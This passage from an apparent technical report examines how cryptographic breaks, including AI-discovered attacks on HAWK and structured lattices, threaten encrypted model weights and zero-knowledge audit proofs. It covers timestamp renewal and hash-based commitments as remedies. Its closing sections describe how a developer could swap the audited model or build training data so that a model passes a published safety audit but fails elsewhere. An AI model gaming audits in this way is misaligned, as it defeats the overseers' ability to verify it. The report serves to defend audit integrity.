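Experts disagree about what comes next. Anthropic told the BBC that the method could not be extended into a practical threat, according to a report that Tsai quotes. CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will make real systems easier to break. Aaronson points out that constants "can be and very often are improved", but the constant here is in the exponent. A thousandfold speed-up would only reduce 2^1000 to 2^990. A practical attack on ML-KEM would have to shrink the exponent about tenfold, which probably requires a new idea.

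The same investigation made unstructured lattices look stronger. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on them, and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. Other papers in the collection strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured schemes. The best-known theoretical support is Regev's 2005 theorem, which shows that anyone who could solve random LWE problems could also use a quantum computer to solve certain hard problems on every lattice.

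CIRG counts all this as "meaningful evidence" that unstructured systems are secure. The AI's failed attacks are stronger evidence the more effort went into them, and CIRG has asked AI companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into attacking each one.

### What the algorithm means for homomorphic encryption

There appears to be no published estimate of what the attack would cost at homomorphic parameters. CIRG's running time allows only a rough inference.

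Homomorphic encryption is more exposed than ML-KEM in two ways. It uses the lowest possible rank, where poly(k) is smallest, and its modulus is very large compared with the error, which makes every known attack easier. In its favour, n is 65,536 instead of 256, and the attack still gets slower as n grows, though less quickly than cryptographers had assumed.

Suppose the attack on Ring-LWE takes 2^(c · (log₂ n)²) steps for some unknown constant c. The table compares the step counts for three made-up values of c with the conventional estimate for the example set's 1,691-bit modulus.

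| Ring dimension | Conventional estimate | c = 4 | c = 0.75 | c = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 2^128 | 2^1024 | 2^192 | 2^64 |
| 131,072 | At least 2^256 | 2^1156 | 2^217 | 2^72 |

At c = 4, the new attack is useless. At c = 0.75, it still cannot beat lattice reduction on the smaller ring, but the larger ring loses about 40 bits of its intended margin. At c = 0.25, both rings fail, and doubling the dimension adds 8 bits of security instead of 128.

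For ML-KEM-512 the corresponding constant is above 15. It should be lower for Ring-LWE because the rank is lower, but the attack would beat the conventional estimate for a ring of dimension 65,536 only if the constant were below 0.5. The published algorithm therefore probably does not threaten homomorphic ciphertexts either. It would also need far more logical qubits than the 1,200 in Google's elliptic-curve attack. Holding a single ring element with a 1,691-bit modulus takes about 111 million, although scaling the ciphertext down to a smaller modulus would reduce this.

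The more serious problem is that the recommended precautions do not work well for encrypted weights. CIRG advises users of the NIST standards to choose the highest security level they can support. In ML-KEM, that means a higher rank, which makes the new attack much slower. In homomorphic encryption, it normally means a larger ring, which adds very little protection against a quasi-polynomial attack.

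CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. A hybrid is easy to build for key exchange, since the two parties can derive one key from two exchanges. Encrypted weights cannot have a second layer of encryption while the third party computes on them, because the homomorphic operations work only on the inner ciphertext. The third party could encrypt its disks with a different scheme, which would protect the weights from a thief who copies the disks but not from the third party itself.

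The group's third suggestion is to design systems so that owners can quickly replace a broken scheme. That protects future audits but not the ciphertexts that outsiders already hold. For those, the developer is relying on nobody greatly improving an algorithm that was published only in November 2026.

### Slightly subexponential attacks on ordinary computers

CIRG separates Anthropic's result from another group of recent attacks, which need no quantum computer and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, deciding whether a logical formula with n variables has a solution takes time exponential in n.

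*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on Ring-LWE. The document lists ChatGPT as its author, "with a lot of prompting" from Smart. The paper starts with secrets whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, errors spread evenly over W consecutive integers, and a modulus that is a power of two.

1. **Shrink the modulus.** The attacker keeps only the last few binary digits of each equation. If the errors run from −3 to 3, then W = 7 and five digits are enough, so even a 1,500-bit modulus shrinks to 32. With one ring equation in n unknowns, the chance that some wrong secret also fits is at most 2^-n.
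2. **Turn the equation into logic.** The attacker rewrites it as a network of true-or-false constraints. Because multiplication in the ring has a fast method, the network needs only about 5n connections, up to a constant.
3. **Solve the network.** A theorem from the work on the hypothesis solves a network with E connections in time 2^O(E/√log E), slightly less than exponential.

For n = 65,536, the network has about 328,000 connections. With the hidden constants set to 1, the attack takes about 2^77,000 steps, more than the 2^65,536 needed to try every possible secret. Smart confirms that the theorem helps only at astronomical sizes, so the attack is not faster than lattice reduction at any realistic size. The result also depends on the theorem in the supporting preprints, and extending it to other secrets and moduli requires further assumptions.

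Plain LWE has a similar minor weakness. Hu (2026) proves in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* that an ordinary computer can distinguish unstructured LWE from random data in time and memory of 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), for two ranges of modulus and error. At n = 65,536, ln ln n is about 2.4, so any saving is small and the constants could easily cancel it. Hu's proof relies on the random equations being independent, so it does not directly cover ML-KEM, whose equations are related by their structure.

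These two results show little difference between structured and unstructured lattices. The quantum attack shows a larger one, because its exponent grows with the square of a logarithm instead of almost in proportion to n, and no comparable attack exists for plain LWE.

### The cost of removing the structure

A homomorphic scheme based on plain LWE would be safe from Anthropic's algorithm, but it would be far too slow for a language model. The rough figures below are for the example set's dimension and modulus with the ring removed.

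Storage would be manageable because the third party can regenerate the random numbers from a short seed. If they were stored in full, each weight would need its own list of 65,536 random numbers plus one masked value, or about 12.4 MB, and a model with 7 billion weights would take up 87 petabytes. With the seed, only the masked values need to be stored in full, and they come to about 1.3 TB, half the size of the seeded Ring-LWE version.

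Multiplication is the main obstacle to using plain LWE. The product of two Ring-LWE ciphertexts contains one new term, s², where s is the secret key, but in plain LWE it contains every product of two entries of the key. There are about 2.1 billion of these terms, and the developer must publish an encryption of each. To relinearise a single product, the third party has to multiply each term by a list of 65,537 numbers, which takes about 1.4 × 10^14 multiplications.

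That would take one processor core 13 hours at three billion multiplications per second, even if multiplying two 1,500-bit numbers counted as a single step. In the nGraph-HE2 timings, one core relinearises thousands of products at once in 28 milliseconds, though in a smaller ring. Schemes designed for plain LWE avoid most of this work by using a much smaller modulus and shorter lists, but they process only a few bits at a time.

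Raising the rank is a compromise that requires less storage and computation. A developer could replace one polynomial of 65,536 coefficients with eight of 8,192, which leaves the total dimension, and therefore the conventional security estimate, about the same. Each ciphertext would then consist of nine of the smaller polynomials and hold 4,096 weights. The encrypted model would grow 4.5 times, from 5.3 TB to about 24 TB, and each multiplication would produce 36 new terms instead of one.

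In return, the attacker would face poly(8) instead of poly(1). Even if that factor grew only in proportion to the rank, the exponent in the table would be about five times as large, 1,352 (8 × 13²) instead of 256 (16²). The lattice would still be structured, so a better algorithm for higher ranks could undo the gain.

An ordinary backup of the weights, which nobody needs to compute on, can easily avoid structured lattices. A FrodoKEM key exchange would add about 20 KB to a transfer of terabytes.

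## How do assumptions fail without a quantum computer, and with how much warning?

New mathematics can break a hardness assumption on ordinary computers, gradually or suddenly. The pairing curve BN254 has lost about a fifth of its bits of security since 2016, so its users have had ten years to replace it. SIKE, a key exchange designed to resist quantum computers, went from apparently safe to useless within days in 2022. In 2026, AI models began finding attacks too. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, but did not name the algorithms.

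### The slow erosion of BN254

ZKMLOps and PANDA, two of the six proof systems for AI models, use the curve BN254. Finding k from P = kG on the curve itself takes about 2^127 steps. But the pairing satisfies e(P, Q) = e(G, Q)^k, so an attacker can look for k in the pairing's third group instead. That group lies in a finite field with about 2^3048 elements, where the number field sieve works. The sieve collects elements that factor into small pieces, as 60 factors into 2 × 2 × 3 × 5, and combines them into a large system of linear equations to find k. Points on a well-chosen curve have no known equivalent of small factors.

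In a field with F elements, the sieve takes about

exp(c · (ln F)^(1/3) · (ln ln F)^(2/3))

steps. Before 2016, the best known value of c for fields like BN254's was about 1.92. Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu then reduced it to about 1.53. They exploited the field's layered structure and the short formula that generates its prime, which together let the sieve work with smaller numbers that factor more easily. For F = 2^3048, the formula gives about 2^138 steps with the old constant and 2^110 with the new one. It ignores smaller terms, and more detailed estimates put BN254 at roughly 100 bits.

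That is still far out of reach. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) very roughly estimates that the energy for an 85-bit attack would cost $100 million. At that rate, the energy for a 100-bit attack would cost about $3 trillion.

Users have reacted slowly. The cryptocurrency Zcash switched to BLS12-381 in 2018. Ethereum built support for BN254 into its blockchain in October 2017, more than a year after the attack appeared, and added BLS12-381 only in May 2025.

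### The sudden collapse of SIKE

SIKE grew out of a 2011 design by David Jao and Luca De Feo. One party's secret was a walk of 137 steps from one elliptic curve to another, with about three choices at each step. The party published the final curve and the positions where the walk took two fixed points, because the other side needed them to complete the exchange.

Those extra points were SIKE's weakness. At the end of July 2022, less than a month after NIST advanced SIKE to another round of evaluation, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed how to use the points to check the walk almost one step at a time. They relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. There are about 3^137, or 2^217, possible walks, but checking three choices at each of 137 steps takes only about 400 tests.

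Their program recovered a SIKE key of the smallest proposed size in 62 minutes on one processor core, or about 2^43 clock cycles. SIKE's designers had aimed to make this as hard as breaking the standard cipher AES-128. Larger keys would not have helped much, because the attack's running time grows only polynomially with key size.

The one earlier sign of trouble came in 2017, when Christophe Petit showed that the extra points helped an attacker against unusual versions of the scheme, though not against the version that became SIKE.

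Few people depended on SIKE when it failed. Google and Cloudflare had tested it on live web traffic in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve key exchange, so an eavesdropper who recorded that traffic would have to break both to read it. Homomorphically encrypted weights have no second encryption scheme protecting them.

### The AI attack on HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme from 2022. Its public key gives the lengths of a set of vectors and the angles between them, which describe a simple grid in disguise. Anyone who can recover the grid from this description can forge signatures. This task is a version of the lattice isomorphism problem and was still new. According to the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), NIST had encouraged researchers to study it further.

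In May 2026 NIST chose HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round of a signature competition. On 28 July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK.

Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that an attacker could roughly halve the dimension of the problem by finding a nontrivial automorphism, a symmetry of the lattice beyond the obvious ones. But according to Anthropic, they had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

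Mythos found a symmetry related to replacing X with −X. This replacement changes the sign of the odd powers and leaves the even ones alone, so 3 + 5X + 2X² becomes 3 − 5X + 2X². The attack uses the symmetry to build a smaller lattice from the public key, finds short vectors in it, and reconstructs a working signing key. Van Gent told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that, in hindsight, only one modest step had been missing.

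The Hacker News gives Anthropic's estimates of the work needed before and after the attack. The figures for the two larger versions are counts of logic gates.

| Version | Before | After | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small challenge for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 | 26 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

Anthropic's code is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on a 96-core server. If the work fell by 26 bits, the same server would previously have needed about 28,000 years. The two full-sized versions of HAWK lost more bits of security but a smaller share of their total, and attacking them is still impractical.

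The HAWK team confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, one day after the announcement. Doubling the parameters would have restored the scheme's security but made it uncompetitive. The work took Mythos about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialise in lattices.

### Other AI attacks in 2026

The same model made much less progress against AES, which dates from 1998. For about the same $100,000, it sped up an attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, or about 8 to 10 bits. The attacker would still need about 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one key, and the full cipher remains safe. This is mildly encouraging for hash-based proofs, because SHA-256, like AES, mixes its input through many rounds and has little algebraic structure to exploit.

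AI has also found attacks that don't weaken the underlying mathematical problem. Olejnik, a security researcher, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki use a method they call "AI grinding", in which AI proposes many possible flaws and the researchers trust none of them without checking. One flaw was in a commitment scheme based on Ring-LWR, a relative of Ring-LWE that rounds numbers instead of adding random errors. The scheme's checking rule multiplied both sides of an equation by a number that could be zero. When it was zero, the equation became 0 = 0, so the same commitment could open to any message. This also broke the soundness of the proofs built on the scheme.

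That flaw is in the scheme rather than its hardness assumption, so the scheme fails even if Ring-LWR is hard. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI, includes a similar case. Mythos 5 recovered the key of KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme, by watching how its software reacted to altered ciphertexts. The attack also exposed a mistake in KINDI's published security proof. An auditor therefore needs to examine the whole protocol as well as the problem named in its security claim.

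The table compares the main cases. Ages run from the publication of the scheme or curve family to the attack.

| Case | Age | Fall in security | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| BN254 | 11 years | About 127 bits to 100 | Ten years so far, with no practical attack |
| SIKE, smallest size | 11 years | About 128 bits to an hour on one core | None after publication |
| HAWK-512 | 4 years | 150 bits to 108 | Withdrawn before standardisation |
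| Seven-round AES-128 | 28 years | 8 to 10 bits | No change needed to full AES |

An assumption's age alone is a poor guide to how badly it could fail. BN254 and SIKE were equally old when they were attacked, but BN254 lost about 27 bits of security while SIKE lost nearly all of its security. The attacks on BN254, SIKE and HAWK all exploited extra structure or information that made the schemes efficient or workable. Homomorphic encryption has both a structured ring and published evaluation keys, which give a future attacker more to exploit than plain LWE does.

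### What the government and the AI companies disclosed in December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The same day, the NSA issued its advisory urging faster migration of national security systems.

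The advisory told operators to look for algorithms missing from the NSA's approved lists. Its examples included most elliptic curves and "pairing-based cryptography", according to the text quoted in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026). But the NSA did not describe any of these algorithms as broken or weakened (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

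On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, which contains these main points:

- Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.
- The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.
- They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public, and are unrelated to Anthropic's November lattice papers.
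- The companies reported them to the US government and have restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or the exact timelines of the discoveries.
- Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

The statement names no algorithm and gives no figure for the loss of security.

Most of the more specific claims are inferences or rumours. Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptographic software, infers that an attack that runs on ordinary computers has weakened 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken. Cryptographers can call a curve broken even if it is only weaker than expected. Cook reports speculation that an N-bit elliptic-curve key now provides N/3 bits of security instead of N/2,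 which would reduce P-256 from 128 bits to about 85.

The firmest public sign that P-256 may have weakened is a deadline set by Google. On 3 December, the Chrome security team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from 15 March 2027 the browser would stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to the authorities that certify websites. That gives those authorities and their customers 102 days' notice. Google would have little reason to set such a disruptive deadline if it considered P-256 as strong as before, though it has not said that anyone has broken the curve.

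### What this means for pairing curves

The advisory's mention of pairings is weak evidence against them. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, notes that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family, so leaving out the others does not imply they are insecure. Pairing-based cryptography was not on the approved lists, so it could have appeared among the examples regardless of what the AI companies had found. Valsorda sees the mention as another hint about 256-bit curves, because most pairing-based systems use groups of about that size. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) leaves open whether the weakness extends to pairings.

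Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that a method that only adds and compares points needs about 2^(N/2) steps in a group whose size is an N-bit prime. If the N/3 rumour is true, the new attack must therefore use a specific property of elliptic curves, and its effect on pairings depends on which property it uses.

- **It works on elliptic curves in general.** BN254 would fall to about 85 bits. BLS12-381 has a 255-bit group but 381-bit coordinates, so it would fall to 85 bits if the group size matters and stay at about 127 if the coordinate size does.
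- **It exploits a special feature of P-256.** Pairing curves might then be unaffected.

The rumours could also be wrong about the target. A better method for discrete logarithms in finite fields would weaken pairing curves the same way the 2016 attack did, without affecting P-256. Pairing curves are vulnerable to progress on discrete logarithms in either finite fields or elliptic curves, while P-256 is vulnerable only to progress on the elliptic-curve problem.

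Cook estimates that an 85-bit attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion, which a government could afford. That is too much to spend on faking one safety test, but a single discrete logarithm lets the attacker forge every KZG proof that relies on the same setup ceremony.

A secret attack would also undermine the argument for trusting old proofs, which assumes that nobody could forge one in 2026. If the undisclosed weaknesses make forgery practical on BN254, the few people who know the method might already be able to forge proofs, so even a proof reliably dated to December 2026 could be fake. No public evidence shows this, but a developer choosing a proof system today can avoid this risk by using a hash-based one.

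### Does surviving AI attacks make an assumption safer?

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. CIRG applied similar reasoning to unstructured lattices in November. Valsorda is somewhat reassured that AI companies are studying ML-KEM and ML-DSA and have found only a theoretical attack.

AI may be especially useful for testing neglected schemes. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026) describes many schemes as benefiting from "security by scarcity of human attention". HAWK fits that description because its attackers were one modest step short of success. A scheme that survives a thorough AI search has been tested in a way that many older schemes never were.

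The opposing view is that an assumption's past survival is now weaker evidence that it will hold. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that cryptographers must keep reassessing the confidence they gained from years of failed attacks, because the tools for finding attacks are improving.

A simple model shows how both views can be right. Suppose an assumption has survived T years of research, and that every constant rate of discovery seemed equally likely at the start. The chance that it survives another t years of similar research is then

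T / (T + t).

If an assumption has survived 20 years, its chance of surviving ten more is 20/30, or 67%. If AI makes research ten times as productive, the next decade contains 100 years' worth of work, and the chance falls to 20/120, or 17%. If AI has already done the equivalent of 30 years' work without finding an attack, the chance rises to 50/150, or 33%. The model is too pessimistic for a problem that may have no fast solution. But it shows that a year of failed AI attacks can raise an assumption's chance of lasting ten more years, even though that chance is still lower than it was in 2020.

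An AI model's failure to break a scheme also does not show that no attack exists, or even that human researchers cannot find one. *CryptanalysisBench* tested models on AIMer, a signature scheme for which researchers published an efficient attack after the models' training data ended. None of the models reproduced the attack, although some recovered the secret under easier conditions with far more data.

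The evidence will be harder to interpret if fewer results become public. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography, including discrete logarithms and lattice problems, according to a report in The Information that int08h quotes. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI cryptography research and proposed a "first look" at findings from any future work. Under such rules, someone choosing encryption for model weights in 2030 could see no published attack and not know whether researchers had failed to find one, stopped looking or kept their results secret.

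## How can an audit record stay convincing after its cryptography is broken?

An audit record stays convincing if someone can show that it existed before anyone could forge it. Timestamps can show this, but they also rely on cryptography, so an archive has to renew them. Before a signature scheme or hash function weakens, the archive timestamps the record and its old timestamps again, using stronger algorithms. If it does this too late, it may never be able to prove the original date.

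A signature still counts after its scheme is broken if it was dated before the break, because only the real signer could have made it then. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta pointed this out in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992), soon after digital timestamping was invented. The same reasoning applies to the proof π in the running example.

### Hash-linked timestamps

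The simplest timestamping service adds the time to a file's digest and signs both. But the service can sign a false time, and so can anyone who obtains its private key. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) reduced the need to trust the service by linking all requests into a chain.

Suppose the audit bundle is request number 5,000. Its certificate contains:

- the request number, the time, the client's identity and the bundle's digest;
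- the time, client and digest of request 4,999;
- a hash of the linking information in certificate 4,999, which depends in turn on every earlier request.

A different client will hold certificate 5,001, which will contain the bundle's digest. A suspicious regulator can ask that client for the certificate, then ask the next client for the next one, and continue for as long as it likes.

The service cannot issue a certificate for next year, because it would need the digests of requests that nobody has made yet. Nor can it, in 2033, insert a file into the 2026 part of the chain, because the new links would not match the certificates other clients already hold. The only fraud left is to fabricate a chain so long that the regulator stops checking before the end.

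Publishing the chain's latest hash makes that fraud much harder. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020), a company called Surety has run such a chain since 1995, and the chain's hash appears in the *New York Times*; a forger would therefore have to alter copies of the newspaper in libraries.

Haber and Stornetta note that the links fix the order of events without signatures. Recovering the service's elliptic-curve key with a quantum computer therefore does not help a developer backdate a file, as long as people have kept the neighbouring certificates or the newspaper. But the chain depends completely on its hash function, and if that is broken, every timestamp the service has issued is in doubt.

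### How to renew a timestamp

The 1991 paper suggested renewing a timestamp by timestamping the old certificate. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected this by having the new timestamp cover both the original file and the certificate. The certificate contains only the file's digest, so if someone learns to find a second file with the same digest, a new timestamp on the certificate alone fits both files.

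*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) turned this into a proposed internet standard with two kinds of renewal. If only the signature is weakening, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has a service timestamp the result, which is quick because the archive doesn't have to open the files. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must read every file again, use a new function to hash it together with all its earlier timestamps, and have the service timestamp the result.

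To check the record, a verifier confirms that each timestamp was still secure when the next one was made, and that the last one is secure now. The archive can put many files into one Merkle tree and timestamp only the root. With a million files, each file needs 20 extra hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that it is in the tree.

*EP Evidence Records* (2026), a draft format for such records, refers to the protected file only by its hash and defines each renewal as covering the previous timestamp. An archive using the format should therefore also rehash the file itself whenever it changes hash functions.

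### A record from 2026 to 2046

In this example, a developer finishes an audit with a pairing-based proof in December 2026. The later events are invented.

| Date | Event | Timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The developer completes the bundle | T₁ covers the bundle, using SHA-256 and an elliptic-curve signature |
| June 2029 | Experts expect elliptic curves to fall soon | T₂ covers T₁, using SHA-256 and ML-DSA |
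| December 2032 | A quantum computer breaks elliptic curves | None needed |
| March 2038 | Researchers find weaknesses in SHA-256 | T₃ covers the bundle, T₁ and T₂, using SHA3-512 and SLH-DSA |
| 2041 | Attackers can find a second file for any SHA-256 digest | None needed |
| 2046 | A court examines the record | T₃ is still secure |

The court works backwards.

1. T₃ is secure in 2046, so the bundle, T₁ and T₂ all existed in March 2038.
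2. SHA-256 and ML-DSA were still secure in March 2038, so T₂ is genuine and T₁ existed in June 2029.
3. Elliptic-curve signatures were still secure in June 2029, so T₁ is genuine and the bundle existed in December 2026.
4. Nobody could forge a pairing-based proof in December 2026, so the developer's model really did pass the test.

T₃ must use a version of SLH-DSA built on the SHA-3 family, because the versions built on SHA-256 might fail along with the old digests.

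Now suppose the archive misses the 2029 renewal but does everything else correctly. In 2046, T₃ proves that the bundle and T₁ existed in March 2038. But from December 2032 onwards, anyone with the quantum computer could have forged both the proof and a timestamp dated 2026. The court cannot rule out that someone did this in 2035. Further renewals cannot help, because they only confirm that the files existed in 2038.

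A hash-based proof would survive the same mistake. If nobody could forge it in March 2038, the court can rely on T₃ alone, but it would no longer know the audit took place in 2026.

Real archives renew more often, partly because the certificates of timestamping services expire. *PROPYLA* (2017), a design for long-term storage, assumes a new timestamp every two years, which would mean nine renewals between 2026 and 2046. If an archive has a 1% chance of missing each renewal, its chance of missing at least one is about 9%.

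An archive is far more likely to lose a date through carelessness than through a failure in the mathematics of renewal. *Long-Term Protection of Integrity and Confidentiality* (Geihs, 2018) gave the first formal security proof for the method and calculated how security declines as the chain grows. In one example, which uses hash functions and a public repository, the upper bound on a forger's chance of success rises from 2^-104 after one year to 2^-84 after a century.

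### What the timestamp should cover

The bundle should contain everything a stranger would need to check the proof, including the checking program, the verification key and the public parameters. For a pairing-based proof, it should also contain the transcript of the setup ceremony. Otherwise a dishonest developer could later produce a proof with its own parameters, for which it knows the secret τ, and claim that the audit used them.

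A reliable date does not make a proof convincing if its parameters were insecure when it was made. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a prototype that checks language models using proof parameters from a local test routine. The paper warns that whoever runs the routine may know the secret behind those parameters, so a deployment would need parameters from an authenticated ceremony. Anyone who knew the secret could forge proofs under the test parameters from the first day.

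The signatures show who made and approved the record. If someone breaks elliptic-curve signatures in 2032, a developer could disown an embarrassing audit by claiming that its signature was forged. A timestamp from before the break prevents this, as long as it covers the signature and the archive has kept the certificates that connect the public key to the developer.

| Signature scheme | Size | What would make forgery possible |
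|---|---|---|
| ECDSA on P-256 | 64 bytes | A large quantum computer, or the rumoured attack on ordinary computers |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | A much better algorithm for structured lattices |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | A serious weakness in its hash function |

The size of SLH-DSA signatures hardly matters for an archive. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) covers hospitals and banks that log about 1,000 AI jobs a day. At that rate, signing each job's record separately with SLH-DSA would produce about 29 GB of signatures in ten years. However, existing software may need changes. Kao's record layout reserves at most 256 bytes for a signature, which is too little for either of the quantum-resistant schemes in the table.

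Kao compares three ways to protect such logs against attackers who copy them now and forge entries later. An organisation can sign each new record with both an old and a new scheme, re-sign old records with a new scheme, or timestamp the Merkle root of a whole batch. Kao assumes that the signing key stays inside a trusted environment, but an AI developer holds its own key and could re-sign an altered record, so an independent service has to timestamp the batch.

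### A second commitment to the weights

A Hyrax commitment F to the weights stops being binding once a quantum computer breaks elliptic curves, even if F was timestamped. The developer can prevent later doubts by publishing a second, hash-based commitment to the weights on the same day as F.

The second commitment is useful only if it contains the same model. Otherwise the developer could put a safe model in F, which the audit proof is about, and the model it plans to deploy in the hash. The simplest safeguard is to hash the random numbers ρ used in F along with the weights:

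C = H(r, W, ρ).

If a court orders the developer to open C in 2040, the court can recompute F from W and ρ and check that the result matches the original F. The developer could use a quantum computer to find other random numbers that make F fit another model, but those numbers would not match C. In the earlier toy example, a hash of the original pair (20, 5) would not match the substitute pair (90, 96).

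If C covered only W and not ρ, this check would fail, because a developer that had hashed the wrong model in 2026 could wait for the break and then calculate the ρ that makes F fit that model.

The argument needs slightly more than ordinary binding, which only means that nobody can produce two different openings. A cheat who opens C for the first time in 2040 did not produce two openings of F in 2026, so F could still have been binding then. In *Long-Term Secure Commitments via Extractable-Binding Commitments*, Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017) close this gap with a stronger assumption, that anyone who publishes a commitment must already know its contents. This assumption is plausible for SHA-256 but does not follow from collision resistance.

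The developer can avoid showing the weights to a court by proving the link in zero-knowledge. The statement to prove is "I know W, ρ and r such that F is a commitment to W with random numbers ρ, and H(r, W, ρ) = C." The developer can prove this in 2026, while F is still binding, and timestamp the proof. If it keeps W, ρ and r, it can also prove it later with a newer proof system.

The linking proof must also show that every weight lies in the permitted range, because two different numbers can be equivalent in one commitment but not in the other. In a group with 101 points, 5 and 106 are the same, but their SHA-256 hashes differ. *How to Securely Prolong the Computational Bindingness of Pedersen Commitments* (Demirel and Lancrenon, 2015) solves a similar problem when linking an old Pedersen commitment to a larger new one. Its method keeps the value perfectly hidden, but a larger Pedersen commitment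 would not stop a quantum computer for long.

Proving the link is slow because the proof has to repeat the hash calculation. SHA-256 needs roughly 27,000 elementary constraints for each 64-byte block, or more than 800 for every 16-bit weight. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) reduces this work by using Poseidon, a newer hash function. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) avoids repeating the commitment inside the proof, but it needs an outside commitment that supports addition, such as KZG or Pedersen, so it cannot link a proof directly to a SHA-256 hash.

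Shortcuts can also leak the committed data. Lycklama and colleagues found that several systems reveal a little about it with every proof that reuses the same commitment. They note that Anthropic's FlashProve, a proof system for machine learning, avoids the leak by regularly replacing the commitment to the model. An archive would then need evidence that each new commitment is to the same weights as the last.

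### Proving the result again

As long as C is still binding, a developer that has kept W and r can also replace an old proof by proving the same statement in a newer proof system. The old proof's date then no longer matters, but the developer still needs evidence of when C was made. Without that evidence, the developer could train a new model in 2040, commit to it, and present it as the model from 2026.

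For the new proof, the developer has to keep the weights, the original arithmetic, the program that turned text into tokens, any random seeds, and the rule for deciding what counts as a refusal. The arithmetic matters because small differences in rounding can change a model's answer. For a model that the developer retired years ago, keeping all this in working order may be harder than storing a few terabytes of weights.

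Only the developer can make the new proof. A developer facing a lawsuit may have deleted the weights under an ordinary retention policy, or may claim that it did. Its refusal to prove the result again does not show that the old result was false. A regulator that wants this option has to require the developer to keep the files from the start, and could ask for a new proof every few years to confirm that the files still work.

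The developer has to prove the original statement from the weights in a new system. A new proof that the old checker accepts π would confirm nothing about the model, because the old checker would also accept a forged π.

### When nobody knows the date of the break

All these methods require someone to act before a break, but the first people to find one may keep it secret. IBM's designers of the DES cipher knew in 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, but academic researchers didn't publish it until 1990.

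Suppose the world learns in December 2032 that elliptic curves are broken. A court might think there was a 10% chance that somebody had secretly been able to break them for at least three years, and a 1% chance for at least six. There would then be a 10% chance that somebody could already forge a proof from December 2029 when it was made, and a 1% chance for a proof from December 2026. Proofs therefore lose their value gradually.

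The chance that the developer forged the proof is lower, because the developer would also have needed access to the secret method. This is less reassuring when the developer is Anthropic or OpenAI, since both have unpublished attacks, although nothing suggests that either company can forge audit proofs.

To protect timestamps against this problem, Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two separate evidence records, with different hash functions and timestamping services that use different signature schemes. A developer can do the same with the proof by making a pairing-based version and a hash-based version in 2026. If the chance of a secret break were 1% for the first and 2% for the second, and the breaks were independent, the chance that somebody could forge both would be 0.02%. The real figure is probably higher, because an AI model that can break one system may soon break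 the other.

### What a perfectly preserved record leaves open

Even if every renewal happened on time and the court is certain that the model behind C refused 970 of the 1,000 requests, the model may still have been dangerous. In the running example, the developer could read the published test before committing to the weights, so it could have trained the model to refuse those particular requests.

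In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that produces a model that does well in an audit and badly elsewhere. The attacker builds a training set from the audit questions with their correct answers, then surrounds each one with nearly identical questions that have wrong answers. In one case, a decision tree trained honestly on this data scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data from the same source. The attacker could also prove in zero-knowledge that they had followed the training procedure correctly, because the fault lies in the data.

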